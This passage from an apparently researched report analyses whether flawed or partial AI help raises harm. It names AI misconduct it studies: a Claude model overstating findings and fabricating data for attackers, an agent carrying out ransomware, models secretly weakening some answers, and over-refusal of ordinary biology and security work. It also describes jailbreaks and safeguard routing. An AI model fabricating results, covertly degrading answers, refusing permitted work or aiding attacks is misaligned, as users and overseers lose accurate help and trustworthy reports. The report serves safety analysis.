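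AI errors can also hurt the attackers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Claude frequently overstated its findings to the spies using it and sometimes made up data. For instance, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. An intruder who tries a false password finds out immediately, and the intended victim is better off.

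The clearest case of extra harm involving AI dates from June 2026. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task with little supervision, carried out most of an attack on an unnamed victim. A human operator, whom the security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, chose the target and prepared the equipment. The agent ran more than 600 pieces of code. When one failed, it found the problem and tried a corrected version 31 seconds later. But it encrypted the victim's data without storing the key, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the data.

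People disagree about whether to blame the agent or its operator. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks the operator was unskilled. The operator let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anything stored the keys, and did not supply a bitcoin address for the ransom. Walton worries that people will blame AI and forget the criminal. He is right about who is responsible, but comparing kinds of help means asking whether a more competent helper would have kept the key. An experienced accomplice surely would have, without being told, so the agent's help was flawed even if the operator's instructions were too.

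The agent fixed the error that stopped it but missed another that let it keep running. A failed command usually produces an error message, but a program that fails to save a key can finish normally, so the attack looks successful until somebody tries to undo it.

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that within weeks the operator had a better, purpose-built program whose encryption should be reversible with the attacker's key. It also targeted many more kinds of files, including trained AI models, which Clark estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. In the formula, this change would turn harmful failures into working projects and raise W, the average harm of a working project. This is only one operator, and a criminal may not restore the files even if the design allows it. But Check Point feared this kind of repair in VECT's case.

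These cases are a poor sample of AI-assisted crime. Showing that an AI error caused extra harm usually takes evidence from both the attacker's conversations with the AI and the damage to the victim. AI companies can read the conversations but rarely see the victims. Investigators who examine the damaged computers rarely have the conversations, and IBM could not identify the model behind Slopoly. Companies also publish their most striking cases, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), so cases where a beginner's program did nothing probably go unpublished. In the same document, Anthropic defines uplift partly as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI, but assesses it by speed, scale and depth, which would not necessarily show that a victim had permanently lost its data.

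### How accurate are answers obtained past a safeguard?

Experiments can measure error rates directly, but answers to harmful questions are hard to grade. Judging whether a weapon design would work takes expertise. Even an expert could not tell how far an answer fell short of the model's best without comparing it with one from a version of the model that never refuses.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They instructed or trained several Llama models to refuse these subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded sums to mention things like bombs until the model's existing safeguards made it refuse. They then tried eight jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer questions it would normally refuse, and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax"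 is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so the tax measures only the quality of the help that gets through.

The largest loss of accuracy from a jailbreak was 92 percent. In one of the worst cases, a Llama model that normally solved 94 percent of school problems lost 91 percent of that accuracy, so it solved only about 8 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 percent. But some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so learning to refuse had not made the models less capable. Jailbreaks that got past the safeguards equally often could differ widely in how much they reduced accuracy.

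Some of the wrong answers looked convincing. Asked to solve an arithmetic problem about two drug smugglers' earnings, a model explained its steps in detail but gave a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. People often ask for help because they can't solve the problem themselves, so they might miss a mistake like this.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, which suggested that the problem might persist as AI improved. Newer models have done better. At Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7 percent when it had the most time to think, and 2 percent under the strongest jailbreak.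 The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Llama models were different sizes of a single generation, while the Claude models differed in more than size.

An ordinary user would probably lose more accuracy than these averages suggest. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each combination of jailbreak and question set, and kept the best score. Keeping the best score makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, but a novice with ten conflicting answers has no answer key to show which is best.

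The loss also depends on the type of task. Across all five models, it averaged 21.8 percent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12 percent on those that needed the least. In an early test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost about 40 percent. Real projects are more like that task than a multiple-choice test, so flawed help may have remained fairly common in practice even when multiple-choice scores had almost recovered.

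Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on jailbroken answers being poor when arguing that a model is safe. The results support this advice. Even where poor answers are still common, a safeguard that sometimes fails can still lead to harm, because some of those answers would cause accidents.

### Do models give worse answers to wicked-sounding users?

A model might give worse help because a user sounds malicious, even if nobody has tried to get past a safeguard. In 2026, researchers tested this with 494 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. They wrote two versions of each question that asked for the same thing. In one example, the user's 76-year-old husband has woken up with slurred speech. The user noticed this while sorting receipts, which in one version are fakes for charity money the user has been stealing and in the other are for an honest charity drive.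 The researchers excluded refusals and answers that focused mainly on ethics.

Models gave malicious-sounding users shorter answers that made fewer points. But when these answers contradicted those given to other users, neither was consistently more likely to be right. In reviews of scientific literature, models tended to cite fewer papers for malicious-sounding users but did not consistently invent more papers. In small coding tests, the programs that models wrote for these users worked as well as the others. The researchers also failed to reproduce an earlier finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code for groups hostile to the Chinese Communist Party.

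These effects were small and inconsistent. HealthBench tends to reward long answers, and an AI model judged which statements were correct. Models that third parties had modified not to refuse also gave shorter answers to users who sounded malicious, so ordinary refusal training may not be the cause.

Omissions and errors can have very different consequences. Someone who lacks a necessary step will often notice because the project stops, and may then ask again, look elsewhere or give up. A wrong step is easier to miss, so the person may carry on without noticing. If models mostly leave information out of their answers to malicious users, without adding errors, those answers should lead to more harmless failures and fewer harmful ones than an equal loss of accuracy would.

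The exception is anything a project can lack and still seem to work. JADEPUFFER's agent could encrypt data without saving the key, and an amateur chemist can finish a batch without learning that it is contaminated. Leaving out a warning or a precaution can therefore be as dangerous as a false statement. Counting the points in an answer does not show whether the missing ones were steps or warnings.

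The users were also not told that anything was missing. The researchers had removed answers that included a notice that something was being withheld, so the remaining short answers were not partial help in the sense used here. Someone who receives four pieces of advice instead of six, without such a notice, has no reason to look for the other two.

### Trials with novices

Test scores do not measure what people do with an answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial tested the help they give when those filters do not block it. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2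 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group.

With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with AI users completing the sequence anywhere from a quarter as often to 2.6 times as often as the others. How the other 144 people failed is more relevant to the question of flawed help. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored. AI users also requested their first materials sooner, but they were right about as often as the others, because the models frequently got the specifics wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

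This trial is the best experimental evidence that AI can help people get further without helping more of them finish. If the same happened with amateurs working at home, more projects might reach the point where they could hurt someone. But the participants meant no harm, had safety training and worked in a proper laboratory, and the trial measured progress, not accidents. The AI users also weren't entirely credulous, since they became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them.

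Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit when novices worked only on computers. In this partly randomised study of 57 people, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but their accuracy was still only a little over 17 percent. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

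The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. The novices may have asked poor questions, overruled good answers or failed to use everything the models provided. A novice can therefore still bungle a project with competent help, and better models alone would not prevent every accident.

### Are the errors disappearing?

AI help with software is clearly getting better. IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) quotes a member of IBM's team who called the mediocrity of AI-generated malware "likely temporary". By September, Anthropic was describing individuals who had attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a group of skilled people a year earlier. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware if it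 was detected.

However, better help can lead to more accidents. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an assistant has the same chance p of getting each one right. If any of the first six is wrong, the project fails without causing harm. If those six are right but any of the last four is wrong, it fails harmfully. The chance of a harmful failure is then p⁶ × (1 − p⁴). These assumptions are invented, and real errors would be less independent. For 1,000 projects, the formula gives the following results.

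| Accuracy on each step | Projects that work | Harmful failures | Come to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 15 | 984 |
| 85 percent | 197 | 180 | 623 |
| 95 percent | 599 | 136 | 265 |
| 99 percent | 904 | 37 | 59 |

A poor assistant causes few harmful failures because hardly any project gets far enough to be dangerous. Harmful failures peak at about 88 percent accuracy and then decline, while the number of successful projects keeps rising throughout. Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent removes 99 harmful failures but adds 305 successes, so it reduces total harm only if the average harmful failure is more than about three times as bad as the average success.

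An assistant that corrects its own errors may improve more on the first six steps, where errors stop the project and so are easy to notice, than on the last four, where errors may stay hidden until someone gets hurt. Suppose self-correction raises accuracy to 99 percent on the first six steps but leaves it at 85 percent on the last four. Then out of 1,000 projects, 491 work, 450 fail harmfully and 59 come to nothing. With 85 percent accuracy on all ten steps, 180 would fail harmfully. JADEPUFFER's first attack fits this pattern, because the agent fixed a visible failure in half a minute but lost the key. A still better agent would test whether it could restore the files before it encrypted anything important.

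Ill-meaning users may also be shifting towards weaker models. IBM suspects that a less advanced model wrote Slopoly, and expects most criminals to rely on free, anonymous services or on models they run themselves. Anthropic's September cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and apart from one case of illicit copying, it found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. If safeguards keep ill-meaning users away from the best models, or companies send their requests to weaker ones, more of these users will get help from models that make more mistakes. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 lost more than four times as much of its accuracy when jailbroken as Opus 4.6 did.

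But weaker models improve too, and a newer model can lose some accuracy to a jailbreak and still beat an older one. On all five sets of questions, Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak did better on average than Sonnet 4.5 without one. A model that now fails too early to cause many accidents could cause more as it improves, until it becomes accurate enough for accidents to decline.

For laboratory work and other physical projects, the decline may take longer. The novice trials used models from mid-2025, so their results probably understate what current models can explain. But written advice does not give a novice manual skill, and both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. An amateur with excellent instructions can still be careless, and repeating the step within seconds does not undo a chemical spill.

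## Refusing, answering in part, or using a weaker model

AI companies can decide which requests to answer, how fully to answer them, and which model to use. They usually judge these policies by how much they limit what a bad actor could achieve. A policy that succeeds at this can still increase the number of people whose projects fail and hurt somebody.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this went wrong with o3, which was trained this way. They asked it two questions about setting off fireworks material from a distance. Both required the same technical details, but o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

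Safe-completion, the training method OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on the user's apparent motive. In the first of two training stages, a model drafts example answers using the safety policy for that kind of request, and another model filters out the unsafe ones. The model being trained learns from the remaining examples to answer harmless requests in full, give only general guidance when the details would be dangerous, and decline politely when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

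In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, and two grading models score them from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that follows the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with borderline violations in between. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer does what the user asked, but also if it explains a refusal well or offers a safer alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

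reward = h × s

These invented scores for four answers to the same dangerous question show the effect.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-detailed instructions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Full instructions receive no reward, however helpful they are. A bare refusal receives very little, which encourages the model to find something useful that it can safely offer.

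The half-detailed answer is the most likely to cause accidents, and its reward rank depends on its safety score. With a score of 0.5, it earns less than the general explanation but four times as much as the bare refusal. With a score of 0.1, it would earn 0.08, less than either. So the training strongly discourages half-detailed answers only if the grader scores them as dangerous.

OpenAI's policy on illegal activity forbids "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act, for example with step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

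Wrong instructions are hard to judge under this policy because they make a harmful project easier to start but perhaps no easier to finish. A grader would penalise them if it checks for step-by-step guidance, but might not if it checks whether the guidance would work.

### What the severity scores measure

Yuan and colleagues compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful than o3's.

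GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion again made answers to dual-use requests safer. Answers to malicious requests stayed about as safe overall, but became slightly less safe when the requests were about illegal activity.

The researchers then had a grading model rate each unsafe answer from negligible to high, based on how serious the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so the drop in serious ones was larger than these percentages suggest.

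Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged GPT-5's answers clearly unsafe half as often as o3's.

The severity score probably doesn't capture harm from failed attempts. In their published instructions, Yuan and colleagues told the grading model to identify the main category of harm, then consider likelihood and severity and combine the two. The grader could still consider failed attempts, but the instructions don't mention them or tell it to check whether the answer is correct. An answer that omits an essential precaution might therefore be rated less severe than a complete one because it is less useful to a criminal, even if it is more likely to injure a neighbour.

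This probably does not reverse the overall result. Vaguer answers give people less to act on, so they should usually lead to fewer attempts and therefore fewer accidents, but the study did not measure accidents. Experts could check this by grading the same unsafe answers twice, first assuming that the user succeeds and then assuming that a novice follows the answer exactly with no other help. If the two rankings differed much, companies that train models on the first ranking would be rewarding some of the answers that hurt people.

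### Rating cybersecurity requests

Cybersecurity companies need to attack their own systems to test them, so a ban on everything that looks like an attack would stop a lot of legitimate work. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five properties. The ratings exclude users' stated motives, because attackers can lie about them. The framework does not discuss bungled attacks, so the last column below adds how each property would relate to them.

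| Property | What it measures | Relevance to bungled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Assumes the model completes the request, so it misses the danger of stopping halfway |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm is if the user means ill | Includes whether the harm is reversible, which can depend on whether the attack works |
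| Technical complexity | The expertise that a full and correct answer would show | A high rating suggests that a novice could not spot mistakes |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | A defender who follows bad advice may lose this benefit |
| Expected legitimate use | How often defenders make similar requests | The more often they do, the more of them a flawed answer reaches |

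The framework lets each company decide how to combine the ratings. In the strictest example policy, a model helps only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. More permissive policies use all five properties and allow higher risk when the request has clear defensive value.

Harmful failure would fit best under offensive risk. A rater considering a ransomware request would probably imagine a working program, whose victims can recover their files by paying. If the person asking is likely to lose the decryption key, as the makers of Obscura did for large files, the damage is likely to be permanent and the rating should be higher. Raters could score offensive risk once for a competent attack and once for a bungled one, then use the higher score.

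Linder and colleagues suggest extensions that would help with this, including rating reversibility separately and estimating the gap between the user's own expertise and the expertise in the answer. They propose the gap as a measure of uplift, but a wide gap would also be a warning that the user can't check the result. The gap is hard to estimate, though, because a single request seldom shows how skilled the user is.

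Linder and colleagues argue that a small share of cyberattacks, mostly by highly capable attackers, causes most of the harm. If they are right, the framework misses little of the total harm by ignoring beginners' accidents, which is a reason to leave it unchanged. The malware cases discussed earlier mostly support this, though the Morris worm is the obvious exception. But this reasoning wouldn't apply to a framework for chemistry, where amateurs regularly injure people.

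### The kind of refusal people like

How a model declines may affect what the user does next. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reactions to five kinds of response: flat refusal, refusal with an explanation, refusal with related information, partial compliance and full compliance. Each of the 480 participants read eight questions, along with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine having, and rated prewritten answers. The questions covered areas such as offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy.

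Participants liked full compliance best, whatever motive the researchers gave them. Partial compliance came second, and it hurt their opinion of the model less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Yet the nine AI models the researchers examined rarely complied partially, and the automated graders that companies use in training often ranked partial compliance last.

Zheng and colleagues define "partial compliance" as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that the model is holding back. Users may have liked such answers partly because they didn't realise the model had refused them. Partial compliance in this sense differs from partial help, and it would conflict with Anthropic's rule that Claude must make clear when it is giving less than full help.

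The study did not test giving the same general information while openly labelling it as incomplete. The closest response it tested was a refusal that offered related information. This did worse than partial compliance, but it differed in content as well as openness, so it is unclear how much of partial compliance's popularity came from the useful information and how much from the absence of a refusal.

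The participants also didn't act on the answers, so the results don't show which style leads to fewer accidents. A satisfied user might stop looking for better instructions, which would reduce harm, or might mistake a vague answer for a complete one and go ahead. Participants with a malicious role reacted especially badly to refusals, which may mean that real malicious users would look elsewhere. But the participants were American volunteers playing a part for a few minutes, and someone with a real grievance and a half-finished project might behave differently.

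### Removing hacking material from training

A developer can also make a model less capable at dangerous tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify it. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them or update their safeguards. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open models to advance hacking ability beyond that of existing models.

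Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more additional training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this training had steadily improved the model's hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning that followed. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

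To measure the effect, Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software and counted a task as solved if the model exploited the flaw within three attempts. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the removals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7 percent in Moonshot's test.

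The removals doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent, so they could in principle have increased harmful failures. How many more attempts fail depends on why they fail. If every task is equally hard and attempts are independent, failed attempts rise from about 76 to 110 per 100 tasks. If the model instead solves some tasks on the first attempt and can never solve the others, failed attempts rise from about 29 to 57. Either way, the removals add roughly three failed attempts for each success they prevent.

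If every failed attempt hurt somebody, then by the formula for comparing flawed with competent help, the removals would do more harm than good when the average harmful failure was more than about 0.3 times as bad as the average success. If only one in ten failed attempts hurt somebody, the threshold would be about 3. It may be higher still, because although a failed break-in can crash a computer, most failed break-ins probably leave the target unchanged. On these assumptions, the removals probably reduced harm, though not by much.

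Compared with Kimi K3, the new model should produce both more successful attacks and fewer failed attempts per task. In judging what the release added, the rise from 33.3 to 81 percent therefore matters more than the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up.

The hacking score measures whether the model can break into software, so it also misses whether a file-locking program keeps the key needed to unlock the files, which matters a great deal for extortion. Moonshot may have removed lessons about handling keys safely along with other security material, while leaving the general programming skill needed to write a program that runs. This is speculation, since nobody has published a test of it.

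The Decoder describes Kimi K3 as good at general programming but poor at hacking. It offers a possible explanation, based on US allegations that Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If this is right, one company's refusals can leave gaps in another company's model, and that model's users would have no way of knowing about them.

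### Handing requests to a weaker model

Anthropic chose a different approach for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when they flag a request about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot complete such high-risk requests. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 can be set to refuse flagged requests instead, and that users receive a message when the weaker model takes over.

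Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would secretly weaken its answers about building advanced AI. Critics objected that users had no way to tell, and Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic soon agreed to pass these requests openly to Opus 4.8 as well.

In August, Anthropic explained that flagged biology requests now went to Opus 5, which "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user" as Fable 5. This describes how much help the user gets, not how many errors that help contains. A less capable model might stop when a question is beyond its ability. It might also answer confidently but make a mistake, which a user who came for expert help is unlikely to notice.

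The effect of switching to a weaker model depends on how much weaker it is. In the ten-step example from the discussion of AI errors, accidents were most common when the assistant was good but not excellent. Replacing an excellent model with a slightly weaker one could therefore cause more accidents, while a much weaker one could prevent them. Either substitute would reduce successes. For a project such as a biological weapon, where a success could kill far more people than the typical accident, switching would be worthwhile even if accidents increased.

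In this report's terms, an answer that comes with Fable 5's notice is flawed help with a general warning. Users learn that a weaker model wrote the answer, so they have a reason to check it. But they don't learn which part is wrong, and Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 may not be able to identify it either.

The weaker model doesn't answer every flagged request, because it has its own safeguards. According to an Anthropic help page, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also check every request and can block it or pass certain cybersecurity requests on to Opus 4.8. This should reduce the flawed help that openly malicious users receive. It does much less about requests that look harmless enough to pass the weaker model's checks but are part of a larger harmful project.

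Anthropic could find out how serious the problem is by having specialists review a sample of the substitute models' answers. The specialists would separate answers that stop before the point where a mistake becomes dangerous from those that continue past it. If answers in some field commonly continued past that point, refusing requests in that field would be safer than passing them to a weaker model.

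### Explanations and half-built tools

Turning a general explanation of how ransomware works into a program takes skill, and people without that skill will mostly give up or produce something that does nothing. A program with one part missing is much more dangerous, because the person who has it may be able to start it but not finish or reverse what it does.

One assistant might explain ten parts of a project in outline, while another builds six of them and refuses the rest. Both have given incomplete help and could receive the same score for completeness, but they leave the user in very different positions.

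GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question combined a refusal with a partial answer. It declined to give details, warned that they could lead to unsafe as well as harmful use, and pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals. It also offered a calculation template without numbers, to be filled in from the manufacturer's data. This is a sensible compromise for a trained person, since the manufacturer knows the product best. But a beginner could fill in the template wrongly and trust the result because the method came from an expert source.

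The ten-step example can show what happens when help stops late. As before, a mistake in the first six steps ends the project harmlessly, and a mistake in the last four causes a harmful failure. Suppose a novice working alone gets each step right 60 percent of the time, and help from an assistant raises this to 99 percent. The assistant can refuse at the start, help with the first six steps and then refuse, or help throughout.

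| What the assistant does | Projects that work | Harmful failures | Come to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at the start, and everyone tries alone | 6 | 41 | 953 |
| Stops after six steps, and everyone continues | 122 | 819 | 59 |
| Stops after six steps, and a third continue | 41 | 273 | 686 |
| Helps throughout | 904 | 37 | 59 |

The numbers are again invented, but the pattern does not depend much on their values. If help stops after six steps, nearly everyone reaches the dangerous part of the project and has no help there. If everyone continues anyway, stopping does more harm than helping throughout whenever the average accident is worse than the average success. If only a third continue, stopping does more harm only when the average accident is at least about 3.7 times as bad as the average success.

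Refusing at the start is better than stopping late in both cases, because it leads to fewer successes and fewer accidents. Stopping late would do as well only if about one person in 20 carried on. Presumably many more than that would try after spending hours on a project and seeing it nearly finished.

A late refusal can happen unplanned, because attackers often divide a project into small requests that look innocent separately. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating each request by itself can miss the danger. A model may then help with nine pieces and recognise the danger only at the tenth. Refusing the tenth is still right if that piece would make the attack work, but by then the user has most of a program. The solution is to look at the whole conversation, and where possible at the account's other conversations, early enough for a refusal to prevent harm.

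The harm a partial answer can do also depends on which parts are left out. Ransomware does nothing without the code that locks files, but if it lacks only a way to unlock them, it destroys data. An assistant that removes only the obviously criminal parts of a request might leave out the ransom note and the decryptor, and supply the encryption as an ordinary programming task. Anyone designing a partial answer should ask what would happen if the user ran only that answer.

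### Agents that stop midway

Agents make this problem more serious because they change things themselves. While a chatbot that stops early only leaves the user with an incomplete explanation, an agent that stops halfway through altering a company's servers may leave them broken, even if the user does nothing more.

Linder and colleagues suggest that a future version of their framework could distinguish between helping a user and acting for one, since some companies might allow a model to write code but not to run it. Such a restriction would prevent some half-finished attacks. However, their framework rates requests before any work begins and has no rule for an agent that discovers a danger later.

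Interruptions can also affect legitimate work. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so content the user never typed can trigger them. For example, an agent cleaning up a hacked server might delete the intruder's accounts, change some of the passwords and then open a file that contains malware. If a classifier blocks the agent at this point, the owner is left with a partly changed server and may not know which passwords still work. If a weaker model takes over, it has to finish a job it did not plan.

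The best time to stop a harmful task is before its first irreversible step. JADEPUFFER's agent didn't store the encryption key, so the data couldn't be recovered once it was encrypted. A safeguard that interrupted the agent just before encryption would have saved all of it. Safeguards should therefore assess what an agent is about to do as well as its instructions, and apply the strictest checks to deletion, encryption and anything that spreads.

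Once an agent has stopped, it could leave everything as it is or try to undo its changes. If it holds the only copy of the key to encrypted files, stopping there may destroy the data, so it should restore the files if it can, or at least preserve the key for their owner. Undoing changes is also risky, because the agent may have misjudged an honest user, it may erase evidence that investigators need, or the repair may fail. A reasonable default is to reverse only the changes it can reverse safely, keep a record of everything else and ask a person to take over.

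An agent that says what it left unfinished can help both honest users and criminals. The owner of the half-cleaned server can't repair it without a list of what the agent did and did not change, but a criminal with the same list would know which parts to get elsewhere.

An agent can usually warn of a danger without explaining how to fix it. Telling a would-be extortionist "This program is incomplete, and running it could permanently destroy files" gives him a reason to stop, because destroyed files are worth nothing to him, but doesn't tell him how to build the missing part. The warning still carries some risk, since a persistent user may look for the fault. But if the agent says nothing, the user may run the program believing that it works and permanently destroy the victims' files.

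The agent cannot always warn about a danger without revealing how to fix it, and a warning that files could be destroyed would help a saboteur who wants to destroy them. In such cases, the agent could say that it has stopped, that the work is unfinished and that nobody should use it. This tells the user less, but it is true and still discloses that something is missing.

### Refusing early and refusing too much

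The danger of half-finished work is a reason to refuse before any work begins, and to refuse clearly. A user who mistakes a vague answer for a complete one may start a project that a plain refusal would have prevented.

A model that refuses early in a conversation has the least information about the user. A chemistry student, a worried parent and a would-be poisoner may all start with the same question. After ten more messages, the model would have more evidence of which one it is talking to, but it would also have given the poisoner ten more answers. A company that makes its model refuse earlier will therefore turn away more honest people.

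Anthropic openly accepted this drawback with Fable 5. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, calls the safeguards "deliberately conservative". At launch, they blocked questions about laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, which are everyday subjects for biologists. According to another Anthropic help page, cybersecurity workers should expect frequent fallback to weaker models. Anthropic justifies the biology restrictions by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to restrict the most dangerous subjects but a poor one for restricting questions about fireworks or a broken lock.

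Over-refusal can also cause accidents. Someone who has already mixed dangerous chemicals, or whose child has found a home-made explosive in a mailbox, needs to know to get away and call for help. A model that refuses anything on such subjects would withhold that advice. It would also fail to warn someone thinking of buying home-made drugs that one bad batch can cause permanent paralysis.

Safe-completion has an advantage here because its helpfulness score rewards refusals that also offer useful safety information. This can reduce the number or severity of accidents without helping anyone complete the project. For example, a warning that a home laboratory may poison the children upstairs gives its owner a reason to stop. Advice on better ventilation might protect the children, but it would also help the owner continue.

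How early a model should refuse depends on how much harm the project could do half-finished. Half of a fraudulent letter hurts nobody, so a model can ask another question before deciding whether to write the rest. But an unfinished self-spreading program could reach thousands of strangers, and an incomplete chemical process could explode. For projects like these, a model should decide before it provides the first usable piece, even though it will sometimes refuse a researcher who has a good reason to ask.

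## Giving deliberately wrong answers

Even an early refusal leaves a malicious user free to look for instructions elsewhere. A convincing wrong answer might end the search, because someone who thinks he has what he needs will probably stop looking. Computer security teams have long used the same idea in honeypots, fake systems that attract intruders, waste their time and record what they do.

As the formula showed, decoys reduce harm only if they divert people who would otherwise have succeeded. Those people must also fail harmlessly, which is harder to arrange. Two government operations that predate chatbots had very different results on this second condition.

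### Poisoned alcohol and a page of cupcakes

During Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, American factories could still use alcohol to make paint, solvents and other goods. Manufacturers had to make this alcohol undrinkable, under a rule that originally protected the liquor tax. Bootleggers diverted it, paid chemists to clean it and sold it as drink. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring more poisonous additives. People kept drinking, and New York City's chief medical examiner, Charles Norris, publicly blamed the government for the deaths.

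Nobody knows how many people the additives killed. The science writer Deborah Blum popularized the usual figure of at least 10,000 in 2010, attributing it only to "some estimates". Local officials recorded deaths from bad liquor inconsistently, and some poisonous liquor came from careless distilling and contained no government additive. A toll in the thousands is plausible.

The government acted openly, and the original containers carried warnings. Bootleggers hid the danger by selling the contents as ordinary liquor, but officials knew about this trade and could foresee that the poison would reach people who had never seen a warning. A chatbot's wrong answer about making a drug could similarly hurt the drug maker's customers, who would never see the conversation.

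The British operation was much gentler. In 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen released an English-language online magazine that included instructions for a bomb. According to press reports a year later, British intelligence had tampered with the file and replaced most of the magazine with the code of a web page of cupcake recipes. Readers apparently saw meaningless characters, not the readable recipes of the popular story. Nobody could have hurt anyone by following either one.

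The file was also obviously faulty, and the publishers released an intact copy about two weeks later. The surviving Boston Marathon bomber reportedly told investigators in 2013 that he and his brother had learned from the magazine. Bomb instructions with one subtle mistake might have circulated for longer before being corrected, but such a mistake can kill people nearby.

The same conflict applies to decoy answers from chatbots. The more plausible a wrong answer is, the longer it will fool somebody, but the more likely that person is to act on it.

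### Models that pretend to comply

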